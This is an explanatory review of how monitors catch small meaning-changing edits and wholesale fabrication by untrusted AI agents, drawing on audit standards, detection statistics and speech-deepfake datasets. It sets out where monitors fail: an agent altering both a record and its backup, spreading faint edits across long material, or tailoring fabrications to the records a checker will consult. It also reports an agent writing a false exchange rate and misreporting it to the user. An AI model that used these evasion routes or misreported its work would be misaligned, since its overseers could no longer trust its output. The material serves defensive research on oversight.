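# Detecting Small Meaning-Changing Edits and Wholesale Fabrication by AI Agents

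## What separates a local edit from a wholesale fabrication

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps, opening files, running programs, editing documents and reporting the result. People hand work to agents to avoid doing it themselves, so checking the result has to take less effort than doing the work. The checker, or *monitor*, may be a person, an ordinary program or a second AI model. Safety researchers often assume an *untrusted agent*, one whose output may be wrong or deliberately false, and ask what the monitor would catch.

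A *local edit* is a small change to otherwise genuine material that alters what the material says or does. For example, an agent asked to make the dates consistent and correct the spelling in a 200-row expense ledger might do both, but also change 1,480 to 14,800 in one row. A *wholesale fabrication* is material that is entirely invented or generated and presented as genuine. For example, an agent asked for a quarterly report might find no data and make up the whole report, including revenue, margins and a paragraph on regional growth.

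Either one could be considered harder to catch. The false row sits among 199 accurate ones, but anyone who kept the old ledger can find it by comparing the two versions. The fabricated report has no true version to compare it with, though it is false throughout.

Other professions draw a similar distinction slightly differently. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US Public Health Service, defines fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification as manipulating the research, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. By that definition, a scientist who invents one measurement among 200 has fabricated it, although to a checker the case looks like a local edit. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), from the standards board IAASB, covers both forms by requiring auditors to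 investigate further if they suspect that a document is not authentic or that someone has modified its terms without disclosure.

### Four things that "small" can mean

People who call an alteration small may mean how much of the item changed, how far its meaning shifted, whether an original survives, or whether anyone intended the change, and these vary independently.

The *altered share* is the fraction of an item that has changed. In the ledger it is one row in 200, or 0.5%. If each row has five cells, it is also one cell in 1,000, or 0.1%, so a figure for the share means little without its unit. *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of speech recordings that mix genuine and computer-generated segments, and measures the share as the duration of the generated segments divided by the total duration. Any slice containing some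 generated sound is labelled fake, so the percentage labelled fake rises with the length of the slice. Across the evaluation recordings, including the genuine ones, it is 38% for 20-millisecond slices, 71% for 640-millisecond slices and 90% for whole recordings.

The share that changed also depends on which layer is measured. *Partially Edited Audio*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that some speech editors rebuild the whole recording to change a word. Every sample of the signal is then new, although all but one of the words are the speaker's own. Likewise, an agent that saves the ledger in another file format may change nearly every byte but only one amount. The survey's definition therefore separates how much was altered from whether the process began with an existing recording.

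How much an edit changes the meaning is separate from how much text it changes. *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization* (Fursule, Nallaguntla et al., 2026) sorts speech edits by the kind of content they touch, the change in meaning and the operation (substitution, insertion or deletion). "Cup" to "mug" and "happy" to "sad" are both one-word substitutions, but only the second changes the meaning substantially, as does changing "won the election" to "stole the election". In the ledger, rewriting all 200 dates in a new format would alter every row but no fact.

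Auditors and regulators mostly care about this second scale. *Auditing Standard No. 14*, from the US audit regulator PCAOB, warns that relatively small misstatements can be material, and gives the example of a minor illegal payment that could lead to a large liability. A small misstatement may also be material because someone made it on purpose. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's summary of the guidelines on the EU's AI Act, providers need not mark standard editing as AI output if it doesn't change the substance or meaning.

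Experiments do not always use edits chosen to change meaning. PartialSpoof contains segments swapped without regard to what the sentences meant, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this only approximates speech meant to mislead a listener. LAV-DF replaces key words with their antonyms, according to the survey *Manipulated Regions Localization For Partially Deepfake Audio* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The two datasets therefore test different things, even when the same share of a recording is altered.

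Whether an original exists depends on the circumstances of the task. If the company kept the ledger from before the agent tidied it, a reviewer can compare the false 14,800 with the true 1,480. If the agent typed the ledger up from paper receipts that the company then threw away, the same error has no original to check it against. The invented report never had an original, but a reviewer may still be able to check it against other records, such as bank statements or the sales system. An invoice number that matches no invoice is good evidence of fabrication.

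The remaining difference is intent, which the IAASB uses to distinguish fraud from error. An altered cell looks the same in either case. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that agents editing documents unintentionally introduce rare but severe errors and give no sign of having done so.

 

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), which tests agents with false claims, includes a case that is harder to classify. A user pastes in a line saying the approved dollar-to-euro rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88, but the company's records give 0.92. One model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had a sub-agent write 0.88 into the file, then told the user that the rate card now matched the live Treasury figure. One value was wrong, and nothing in the episode suggests that the model planned to deceive the user.

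The US research regulation published by the Office of Research Integrity (2025) has terms for intermediate cases. A person acts intentionally when they aim to carry out the act, knowingly when they are aware of it, and recklessly when they are indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The exchange-rate case is closest to recklessness, if these terms apply to software at all.

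A checker cannot determine any of this from the altered cell alone. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) tells investigators to examine the raw data and notebooks, and to ask whether the problem occurred once or is part of a pattern, and whether most of the errors push the data towards the hypothesis. For audio, the survey by Zhang and colleagues similarly says that harm depends on disclosure, consent and what the listener was relying on, none of which the waveform contains.

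Intent still matters to detection, because an agent that alters a record deliberately can do so where the checks are weakest. The IAASB cautions that audit procedures that find error may miss fraud. It considers the risk of missing fraud higher still when managers commit it, because they can often manipulate the records or override the controls. An agent that can write to both a ledger and its backup is in a similar position. Catching agents' accidental errors is therefore only weak evidence that the same checks would catch deliberate deception.

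### What the checker looks for, and what it has to hand

*Detection* means deciding whether an item contains any false or altered part, and *localization* means finding which part. After the ledger is correctly judged "altered", someone still has to go through 200 rows to find the change. The invented report needs almost no localization after detection, because every part is suspect once the whole report is.

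The two tasks also need separate scoring. Someone who marks every row of the ledger as genuine is 99.5% accurate (199 of 200 rows) but detects no false rows.

Checks also differ in what the checker has to work with. In a *blind check*, the checker has only the item itself. In the ledger, the checker might notice that 14,800 is a strange price for a train ticket, or that the column no longer adds up to the stated total. In the report, the checker might look for figures that contradict one another, or for traces of machine-written prose. If the agent has changed the ledger's total to match and chosen a row where 14,800 is plausible, a blind check offers very little evidence of the edit.

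A *reference check* compares the item with a trusted original or source. A program that compares the old ledger with the new one will list the changed amount without interpreting the accounts, but it will also list every other change the agent made. If the agent reformatted 200 dates and corrected 30 spellings, the false amount is one of 231 differences, and somebody still has to recognise it as the one that matters. The reference must also be stored where the agent can't edit it, or the agent can alter both copies.

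### Counting the errors

Suppose experimenters give a monitor 1,000 ledgers, 100 of which contain a *planted change*, an alteration the experimenters insert so that they know the right answer. The monitor gives each ledger a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered ledgers | 80 caught | 20 misses | 100 |
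| Genuine ledgers | 45 false alarms | 855 cleared | 900 |

The miss rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. (Terms differ between fields. Fursule and colleagues call a miss a false acceptance because the system has accepted a fake.) Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. If a lower setting leaves 10 misses and 90 false alarms, both rates are 10%. This shared value is the *equal error rate* (EER), and a lower EER is better.

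An EER does not reflect how rare alterations are in practice. If only 10 of 1,000 ledgers were altered, the same monitor at the same setting would catch 9 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so about one flag in twelve would be correct.

*AUROC* measures a monitor's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random altered ledger above a random genuine one. The 100 altered and 900 genuine ledgers make 90,000 pairs, and a monitor that orders 85,500 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be practical, so two monitors with equal AUROC can differ widely at the threshold a company would use.

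Work on localization often also reports F1, which combines precision P (the proportion of flags that are right) and recall R (the proportion of altered parts found) as 2PR/(P + R). In the table, precision is 80 out of 125, recall is 80 out of 100, and F1 is 0.71. Correctly cleared genuine rows do not enter the formula, so a large number of easy ones cannot inflate F1.

### What a fair comparison needs

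To compare how hard local edits and fabrications are to catch, an experiment has to test the same checker on both. The checker's training also has to include both, because a checker trained only on invented reports has had no chance to learn what an altered row looks like.

A comparison of local edits and wholesale fabrications also has to use matching material. An altered ledger and an invented report differ in length, layout and subject as well as in the kind of falsehood. A cleaner design is to make two false versions of each genuine ledger, one with a single changed row and one that is entirely invented.

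False alarms need the most care, since a monitor that flags everything catches every edit and every fabrication. Comparing the equal error rate (EER) for edits with the EER for fabrications can mislead, because each may belong to a different threshold, while a monitor in use generally has one. A better comparison fixes the threshold so that, say, 5% of genuine items raise an alarm, and then compares the miss rates for edits and fabrications. Breaking the results down further also helps, as Fursule and colleagues argue, because a single overall score can hide poor performance on one kind of edit.

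All this assumes that an experiment includes both partial and complete fakes, and many do not. He and colleagues list nine collections of partly faked audio and give counts for seven. Three of the seven, including PartialSpoof, contain no fully fake recordings. The Chinese collection HAD is balanced, with 53,612 recordings each of real, partly fake and fully fake audio. In video, *FakeParts* (2025) compares partial manipulations with fully synthetic clips.

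A study that tests only local edits can still show how detection varies with the size or type of edit. However, its error rate is not directly comparable to a fabrication error rate from another paper that used a different detector and different recordings. Researchers can sometimes take the missing fabrications from an existing dataset. For example, PartialSpoof draws on an older database of fully faked speech, so researchers can test the same detector on both collections.

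The evidence comes from several kinds of work. Statistical theory relates the share of content altered to the strength of the signal a detector receives. Speech researchers replace a few words in genuine recordings. Image and video researchers use *inpainting*, which fills a chosen region with generated content. Document forgery researchers alter amounts, names and dates in scans. Other experiments measure what listeners and viewers notice unaided. Researchers also change single claims in otherwise accurate text and plant small flaws in working code. Records of agents at work show which errors they introduce or invent on their own. Monitoring trials compare the checks a company could run on an agent's output.

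## Why a small altered share weakens a detector's signal

An automatic detector usually splits an item into pieces, such as slices of a recording, patches of a picture or sentences of a document. It gives each piece a suspicion score and combines the scores into one verdict. Genuine pieces vary, so every score contains some noise. How much one false piece changes the verdict depends on how the detector combines the scores.

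Suppose a blind check scores each of an item's 50 segments. Genuine segments' scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and fake segments' scores vary just as much around 3. Suppose also that the noise is independent, so an unusually high score in one genuine segment doesn't help predict the score of the next. Finally, assume that being fake shifts a segment's score by the same average amount whether it is the only fake segment or one of 50.

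### Averaging the segments

The average of 50 independent scores varies much less than any one of them. Its standard deviation, called the standard error, is 1/√50, or about 0.141. If all 50 segments are fake, the average rises from 0 to 3, or about 21 standard errors (3/0.141), so any sensible threshold would detect the change.

If one segment is fake, the average rises by only 3/50, or 0.06. That is 0.42 standard errors, well within the ordinary variation between genuine items. Keeping false alarms at 5% requires a threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero. An item with one fake segment exceeds that threshold when its noise is greater than 1.645 − 0.42, or about 1.22 standard errors, which happens 11% of the time. Genuine items exceed it 5% of the time, so a flag is only weak evidence that an item contains a fake segment.

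In general, k fake segments among n, each shifted by μ, move the average by kμ/√n standard errors. One fake in 50 is therefore as hard to see as 10 in 5,000, although the altered share has dropped from 2% to 0.2%. An editor working on longer material can make more changes at the same risk, provided the number grows no faster than the square root of the length. Research on steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files, has a parallel result. According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey of that field, a sender without perfect knowledge of what normal images look like must keep the hidden payload proportional to √n over n images, or face near-certain discovery. (For edited images, a bound on statistical divergence expresses a similar dilution.)

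### Taking the highest score

A detector can instead use the score of the single most suspicious segment rather than the average. The other 49 segments no longer dilute the fake one, but each adds another chance of a false alarm. If all 50 segments are genuine, keeping them all below the threshold 95% of the time requires each to stay below it with probability 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.99897, which puts the threshold at 3.08.

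A fake segment's score, centred on 3, exceeds the 3.08 threshold about 47% of the time. Occasionally one of the 49 genuine segments exceeds it when the fake one doesn't, which raises the catch rate to 49%. This is more than four times the catch rate for averaging, at the same false alarm rate.

The highest score is not always the better choice, as the last row below shows.

| Fake segments out of 50 | Shift in each fake | Caught by the average | Caught by the highest score |
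|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 3 | 21% | 73% |
| 4 | 3 | 52% | 92% |
| 50 | 3 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 97% | 22% |

A detector can still catch a fabrication that leaves only a faint trace in each segment, because the traces add up. A local edit changes only one segment, so that segment must stand out on its own, and it must stand out more in a longer item. With 500 segments, the threshold for the highest score rises to 3.71, and the catch rate for a single fake segment falls from 49% to 28%.

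*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in a working system. Its probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged over the prompt missed 13.69% of short harmful prompts and 99.13% of harmful requests attached to whole code repositories. Harmless prompts built in much the same way had an average length of more than 900,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads. A probe that used maximum scores missed only 0.4% of the long attacks, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% on short harmless prompts to 7.76% on long ones. When harmful items are rare, an increase that large can make false alarms outnumber correct detections.

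The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work averages within ten-token windows and takes the highest result. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.23% of long harmless prompts. Averaging over a short window helps when the suspicious material is contiguous, because it reduces the noise before it dilutes the signal. Speech detectors also have to choose how to pool the scores of many short frames. These figures show how pooling behaves but give no error rate for altered documents, because the probes were trained only on shorter prompts and tested on harmful requests rather than edits.

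### Many faint edits

Many faint changes that an agent makes across a very long item are harder to detect than one conspicuous edit or a complete fabrication. Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, of which about 1,000 came from a distribution shifted upward by 2 (*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, 2014).

At 5% false alarms, the average would catch such an item about 64% of the time and the highest score about 39%. Counting how many scores exceed 4 works better. A wholly genuine item has about 32 such scores, give or take 6. The altered item has about 55, because 23 of its shifted scores also exceed 4. An alarm at 42 or more would catch it about 96% of the time. A threshold of 4 works better than 2, where the altered scores centre, because around 23,000 genuine segments score above 2. Fewer altered scores exceed 4, but they make up a much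 larger proportion of the scores above it.

That count works only if the checker knows which cutoff to use. A method called *higher criticism* avoids this problem by trying a range of cutoffs. For each one, it takes the difference between the number of scores above the cutoff and the number expected by chance, then divides it by its standard deviation. It keeps the largest result. In Donoho and Jin's simulation, its values for altered and unaltered data were well separated.

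Even so, the checker could not locate the edits. Of the 55 segments that score above 4, 32 are genuine, and 977 of the 1,000 altered segments score below that threshold.

### Knowing that something changed, but not where

Statisticians have worked out exactly when this happens. In the model that Donoho and Jin (2004) set out in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, a genuine item's n scores all come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In an altered item, each score has a small probability ε of coming from a normal distribution with mean μ instead. Two exponents tie these quantities to the length of the item:

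ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r log n), with natural logarithms.

The exponent β measures how rare altered segments are. At β = 1/2, about √n segments are altered, and as β approaches 1, the number falls towards one. The exponent r measures how strong a trace each alteration leaves. At r = 1, an altered segment's expected score is about as high as the highest score among n genuine segments.

The *detection boundary* gives the least strength at which detection is possible:

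- r = β − 1/2, when β lies between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², when β lies between 3/4 and 1

Above the boundary, some test has miss and false-alarm rates that both shrink to zero as n grows. Below it, the two rates add up to 1 for every test, which is no better than guessing. The mathematician Yuri Ingster proved this first, and Jin later reached it independently. Ingster's *Minimax detection of a signal* states the conditions in different notation, but substituting n^(1−β) for the number of shifted scores and √(2r log n) for their size gives the same two formulas.

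The boundary also indicates which detector to use. Donoho and Jin prove that the classical method of summing the evidence from all segments fails in the limit whenever β exceeds 1/2. When β is above 3/4, the highest score does as well as any test can. For a million segments, this means that summing needs more than about 1,000 altered segments to be reliable, and the highest score is the natural choice when fewer than about 30 are altered. Higher criticism reaches the boundary across the whole range and does not require β or r as inputs.

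Identifying which segments were altered requires a stronger trace than detecting that some were. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) gives the conditions. The last column applies them to 100 altered segments in a million, where β is 2/3.

| Aim | Condition | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is altered | r above the detection boundary | 2.1 |
| Find most of the altered segments | r > β | 4.3 |
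| Find all of them, with no false flags | r > (1 + √(1 − β))² | 8.3 |

When the shift is between 2.1 and 4.3, a checker can tell that the item has been altered but cannot locate most of the changes. In that range, even the best procedure makes about as many mistakes as one that marks every segment as genuine, though it may still identify a few extreme cases.

For a single edit, this region nearly disappears, because all three conditions approach r = 1 as β approaches 1. In the 50-segment example, when the highest score catches a lone fake, the fake segment itself has nearly always crossed the threshold, so the alarm also gives its location. An agent that scatters many faint changes poses a different detection problem from one that changes a single figure, even though people would call both kinds of edit small.

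These limits apply to very large n, and practical performance can fall well short of them. In the 50-segment example, the shift of 3 is slightly above the limiting value for a lone edit, √(2 log 50) or 2.80, yet the detector misses half the fakes. Close to the boundary, the required length can be impractically large. For β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, which is detectable in theory, Donoho and Jin calculate an expected signal of 2.29 at ten billion observations, still below the noise benchmark of 2.50.

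Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, used higher criticism to look for human sentences inserted into AI-written articles. They scored each sentence by how predictable its words were to a language model. At a 5% false alarm rate, the method had some power with 50 sentences and 10% of them edited. In a separate test, it was more accurate than relying on the single most extreme sentence. They also tested 18 biographies in which a human editor had changed 10% to 29% of the sentences. The better of two scoring models flagged 12 edited versions and 3 unedited ones.

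Those shares are far larger than one sentence in 50. The test also looks for a change of author, not for a false statement. If an agent wrote the whole report and falsified one figure, the false sentence would have the same author as the rest. The shift would be close to zero, and no way of combining the scores would reveal the false sentence.

The gap between detecting and locating is even wider for watermarked text, which carries a hidden statistical pattern that a model adds as it writes. In *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied how to identify the words that still carry the watermark after someone has edited the text. They prove that reliably picking out even some of these words is strictly harder than detecting that any remain. In their model, no rule that judges each word by its own score can sort every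 word correctly, however much text there is. In the normal-score model, by contrast, complete recovery is possible when the trace is strong enough.

### When the surroundings are genuine

So far we have treated segments as independent, but in real material they rarely are. For example, the same microphone records a whole interview, and the same clerk fills in a whole ledger. Hall and Jin (2009), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, show that sparse changes are hardest to detect when the noise is independent. If neighbouring segments share their noise, a detector can estimate the noise from one segment and remove it from the other.

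Suppose three-quarters of the noise variance in the 50-segment example is common to all the segments. The remaining noise is specific to each segment and has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the detector compares each segment with the average of the other 49, the common noise cancels, and a single fake stands almost 6 standard deviations above that average. With the threshold still near 3.08, the catch rate rises from 49% to more than 99%.

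The same shared noise makes a fabrication harder to catch. Averaging no longer removes most of the noise, so the standard error rises from 0.14 to 0.87, and a complete fabrication moves the average by 3.5 standard errors instead of 21. The average still catches about 96% of complete fabrications. Comparing segments with their neighbours flags only 5% of them, which is its false-alarm rate, because all 50 segments have shifted by the same amount and the differences between them are unchanged. A detector that looks for inconsistency within an item can therefore do very well on local edits but be useless against complete fabrications.

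This argument assumes that the edit doesn't match its surroundings. A generator with access to the genuine material may copy its room noise or writing style, which would make the shift smaller.

An edit can also be inconsistent with the genuine material around it. In the ledger, an entry changed from 1,480 to 14,800 no longer fits the column total, and perhaps no longer matches a quantity multiplied by a price or the next month's opening balance. An agent can change those entries as well, but this increases the altered share. If concealing one false entry means altering three others, and each leaves the same trace as in the 50-segment example, the highest-score detector's catch rate rises from 49% to 92%. An agent that invents the whole ledger can choose numbers that add up from the start. These inconsistencies arise only when the edited text is linked to other genuine material, and a free-standing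 sentence in a report may have no such links.

### When there is something to check against

Comparing a copy against a trusted original eliminates dilution. Unchanged segments match exactly, so they add no noise that could mask a false one. The comparison detects one changed segment in 50 as reliably as 50 in 50, and it shows where the changes are. This assumes that the original is authentic and the agent cannot edit it, that the checker can align the two versions, and that copying leaves legitimate content identical. The comparison will also flag any authorised changes along with false ones.

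A small altered share is also harder to detect if the checker compares only a sample. Suppose an auditor checks 10 of 200 ledger rows, chosen at random, against the receipts. If one row is false, the chance that the sample includes it is 10/200, or 5%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 190 rows. If the whole ledger is invented and no receipts match, checking one row is enough to find a false entry.

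A fabrication has no original to compare it with, but it makes more false claims than a small edit does, so a checker has more chances to catch one. If each false claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting a record the checker consults, the chance of at least one contradiction among 50 false claims is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

This calculation assumes that the claims are independent and that the checker looks up all of them. Both assumptions overstate the checker's chance of catching a fabrication. Invented claims are often linked. If a company does not exist, its address, director and invoices are all false, but if no register covers that company, the checker may never find a record that contradicts any of them. An agent can also make its inventions vague or place them where no records exist. If it has read the records the checker will use, it can write a fabrication consistent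 with all of them.

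## Speech recordings with a few words replaced

Until 2021, public collections of fake speech contained only recordings that were fake from start to finish. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built the PartialSpoof collection, described in *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio*, to find out whether a detector trained on fully fake recordings would also catch a fake passage inside a genuine one. They tested the same detector on local edits and wholesale fabrications.

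### Full fakes and partial fakes

The researchers started from ASVspoof 2019, a collection of genuine speech and fakes made with 17 kinds of speech synthesis and voice conversion. They located the start and end of each stretch of speech by a vote among three programs that separate speech from silence. They then swapped stretches of similar length between genuine and fake recordings in both directions, so some of the results are mostly genuine and others mostly fake. To make the joins less obvious, they evened out the volume and blended the recordings only in the silence around the speech.

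Their detector analyses the sound in overlapping 20-millisecond frames. A neural network condenses the frames into one vector, or list of numbers, for every 0.16 seconds, which gives 25 vectors for a four-second recording. A second network processes the sequence in both directions, so each vector can reflect the sound before and after it. The detector then averages the vectors and measures how closely the average aligns with a direction that represents genuine speech.

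The network learns the vectors it averages, so training can give a fake slice larger values, and therefore more influence on the average, than a genuine one. Averaging fixed scores would dilute a short edit, as in the 50-segment example. Letting the detector learn a separate weight for each slice made almost no difference (an EER of 6.23% instead of 6.19%).

The researchers trained one version of the detector on full fakes and another on partial fakes, then tested each version on both. The figures are EERs averaged over six training runs.

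| Training data | Tested on full fakes | Tested on partial fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Full fakes | 2.65% | 15.96% |
| Partial fakes | 5.38% | 6.19% |

The detector's error was 2.65% on fabrications and 6.19% on partly fake recordings when each version faced the kind of fake it trained on. This difference of 3.5 percentage points is a better estimate of how much harder partial fakes were for this design than the 13.3-point gap in the first row, where the error on partial fakes is about six times as high as on fabrications. The version in that row had no partial fakes in its training data. Training on them cut the error on them from 15.96% to 6.19%, so 9.8 points of the gap came from unfamiliar material.

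A breakdown by altered share fits this reading. The EER of the version trained on full fakes rose as the share fell, which the dilution calculation would predict, while the EER of the version trained on partial fakes hardly changed.

Even the 3.5-point difference depended on the detector. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech*, replaced the hand-designed sound features with ones from a large pre-trained speech model, and trained the detector with labels for segments of several lengths as well as for whole recordings. The improved detector had an EER of 0.77% on partial fakes and 0.90% on full ones.

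In the 2021 experiment, training on edits alone also doubled the error on full fakes, from 2.65% to 5.38%. A company that retrained its monitor only on edits could therefore make it worse at catching fabrications.

Localization was much harder than detection. When Zhang and colleagues used the version trained on partial fakes to score each 0.16-second slice, the EER was 40.20%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This version had been trained only with labels for whole recordings, so training didn't penalise it for putting the evidence in the wrong place, and its second network could carry evidence from one slice to another. Training with a label for every slice reduced the EER to 16.21%.

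### Choosing words that reverse the meaning

PartialSpoof's swaps are random, so they are weak evidence about an editor who wants to change what a speaker said. Cai, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) selected words by rule for the video collection LAV-DF, described in *Glitch in the Matrix*. Their program looks up antonyms in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and keeps the substitution that most shifts the sentence's sentiment score, a measure of how positive or negative it is. For example, it changes "Vaccinations are safe" to "Vaccinations are dangerous".

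Videos shorter than ten seconds get at most one replacement, and longer ones at most two. A voice-cloning program generates the new word and a second program redraws the lips to match, although in some videos only the sound or only the picture is changed. The fake segments last 0.65 seconds on average.

The antonym rule limits what LAV-DF can test. Sums of money and dates have no antonyms, so the collection contains no edits like changing 1,480 to 14,800. The rule also makes the replacements repetitive, with a few words each accounting for more than 10% of them.

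*AV-Deepfake1M* (Cai, Hayat and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to edit the transcripts instead. The prompt asked it to invert the meaning of a transcript by replacing, deleting or inserting words, with one operation for every ten seconds of video, rounded up. This produced more than 27 times as many different new words as LAV-DF has.

Localizers did far worse on the new collection, AV-Deepfake1M, than on LAV-DF. The usual score, average precision, is higher when a localizer ranks correct intervals above incorrect ones. An interval counts as correct if its overlap with the true interval is at least half of the total time the two cover. BA-TFD+, the method published with LAV-DF, fell from 96.3 out of 100 to 44.4, and another method, UMMAFormer, fell from 98.8 to 51.6.

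The choice of words may have had little to do with this, because AV-Deepfake1M also has more realistic voices and lips, and its fake segments take up a smaller part of each video. Detection on this collection has since improved. He et al. report that a method called W-TDL reached 94.75 in 2024, though only 50.66 when an interval had to overlap the true one by 95%.

On AV-Deepfake1M, taking the highest score gave a better AUROC than averaging for all five detectors that Cai and colleagues compared, by between 0.05 and 0.10. The best AUROC was still only 0.69. All five detectors examine only the picture, and in some of the videos only the sound is fake.

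### Neural speech editing

PartialSpoof's fake passages came from systems that generated speech without using the surrounding recording. Newer speech editors do use it. A neural codec first converts the recording into a sequence of tokens that it can turn back into sound. The editor removes the tokens for the word to be changed, and a generative model fills the gap using the new transcript and the tokens on either side. This inpainting helps the new word match the speaker's voice and rhythm.

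Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PartialEdit*, used four such editors to make 43,358 altered recordings each. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposed the changes, usually of one word. The researchers then made a second collection by cutting the new word out of the editor's output and pasting it into the original recording, leaving the rest of the original untouched. They trained a whole-recording detector on each collection and on both together.

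| Training data | EER on PartialSpoof | EER on PartialEdit |
|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof | 2.55% | 23.72% |
| PartialEdit | 23.06% | 2.14% |
| Both | 3.00% | 2.61% |

The detector trained on PartialSpoof probably relied on traces that neural editing does not leave. He and colleagues cite evidence that such detectors concentrate on the transitions where PartialSpoof's makers blended two recordings. PartialEdit's final paste also creates joins, but of a different kind, and its generated words come from newer systems. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. A detector trained on either collection fails equally on the other. Training on both removes nearly all of the failure, so the neural edits were unfamiliar to the first detector but not intrinsically hard to detect.

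The pasting step also matters because, without it, the whole recording has passed through the codec, including the words that nobody changed. Zhang, Tian and colleagues trained a localizer with untouched speech as its genuine examples. It had an EER of 3.57% on pasted edits from SSR-Speech, one of the four editors, but 47.14% on edits without the pasting step. It had probably learned to treat codec traces as a sign of fakery, and unpasted edits have these traces throughout. When the genuine examples in training had also passed through a codec, the EER on unpasted edits was 5.30%. An agent that cleans up or compresses a recording for legitimate reasons could cause the same errors.

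Training on fakes from several systems helps mainly with those systems. *SPADE* (Tseng, Fursule and colleagues, 2026) tested localizers on partial fakes from five recent speech generators and editors. A localizer trained on PartialSpoof had an average EER of 46.12%. Training on all five systems lowered the average to 7.71%, but leaving one out sharply raised the error on that system, from 0.78% to 14.65% for the generator XTTS and from 4.62% to 37.73% for F5-TTS.

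A localizer trained only on English edits made with XTTS generalized much better to new languages than to new generators. Its EER averaged 2.25% across 12 languages but was between 41% and 50% on English edits made with the other four generators.

The same researchers also found a case in which larger edits were harder to locate. They trained localizers on recordings with several short edits, then tested them on recordings in which everything between the first and last changed word had been regenerated. Although this increased the altered share, the EER rose from 0.68% to 1.49% in English, from 2.17% to 7.00% in Spanish, and from 5.86% to 27.48% for a localizer trained on English and tested on Spanish. A larger altered share gives a localizer more evidence, but in these tests that didn't make up for having trained only on short edits.

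Detectors that work from sound seem to perform about the same however much an edit changes the meaning. Fursule and colleagues trained localizers on edits from two of PartialEdit's editors, VoiceCraft and SSR-Speech, and sorted the results by type of edit. For one of their two speech models, tested on SSR-Speech edits, the EER was 3.54% when the new word meant the opposite of the old one and 3.59% when it meant something similar. A monitor that checks audio only for traces of generation is therefore no more likely to catch an edit that reverses the meaning than one that barely changes it.

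Deletions were harder to locate than substitutions. With the same model and editor, the EER was 10.38% for deletions and 3.74% for substitutions. This weakness matters because deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning without adding a word. Fursule and colleagues do not know the cause, but deletions may differ from substitutions in length, in the smoothness of the join or in the share of the recording they affect. The editor also affected the EER, which was only 2.28% for deletions made with VoiceCraft.

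### One to three words replaced

The edits in the MIST collection are smaller than most of those in PartialSpoof. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (*Toward Fine-Grained Speech Inpainting Forensics*, 2026) took genuine recordings in six languages and replaced one, two or three separate words in each, producing 496,989 fakes. A language model chose replacements that kept the sentence grammatical but significantly altered its meaning. A voice-cloning system then spoke each new word, using the full original recording as its sample of the speaker. The new words last about a quarter of a second on average.

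Vu and colleagues report that whole-recording detectors trained on fully fake speech give these edits near-zero fake scores. They give figures for only one example, a recording with two replaced words, which a publicly available detector gave a 0.0001 probability of being fake. One recording cannot establish a miss rate, but a score this low would result from either dilution of the fake words by the real speech around them or training data unlike the recording.

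To locate the replaced words, they ran the same detector over half-second windows, merged neighbouring windows that looked suspicious, and re-examined each merged region with 0.15-second windows. They scored the results with F1, counting a proposed segment as correct if it overlapped a replaced word by at least 30% or, more strictly, 50%.

| Words replaced | Average altered share | F1 at 30% overlap | F1 at 50% overlap | Replaced words found at 50% overlap |
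|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 8.3% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

More replaced words made localization slightly easier, but the method failed at every level. (The altered share rises little from two words to three because only recordings of at least ten seconds had three replacements.)

The scoring is strict for such short words. If a half-second window completely contains a replaced word lasting 0.24 seconds, the overlap is 0.24/0.5, or 48%, so the window counts as wrong at the 50% setting even though it would help a person checking the recording. But the results are also poor at the 30% setting, which would count that window as correct.

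Training the detector on short windows from MIST raised its overall F1 at 50% overlap from 1.2% to 29.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from unfamiliar material, as with PartialSpoof and PartialEdit. But the retrained detector still misses many replaced words or misjudges where they begin and end.

This result looks much worse than the EERs of a few per cent on PartialEdit, but the difference doesn't show that MIST's edits are harder to detect because they are smaller. PartialEdit's edits are also usually one word, and the detectors and metrics differ. The EER is calculated over individual frames, whereas this F1 counts only whole words found with roughly the right edges.

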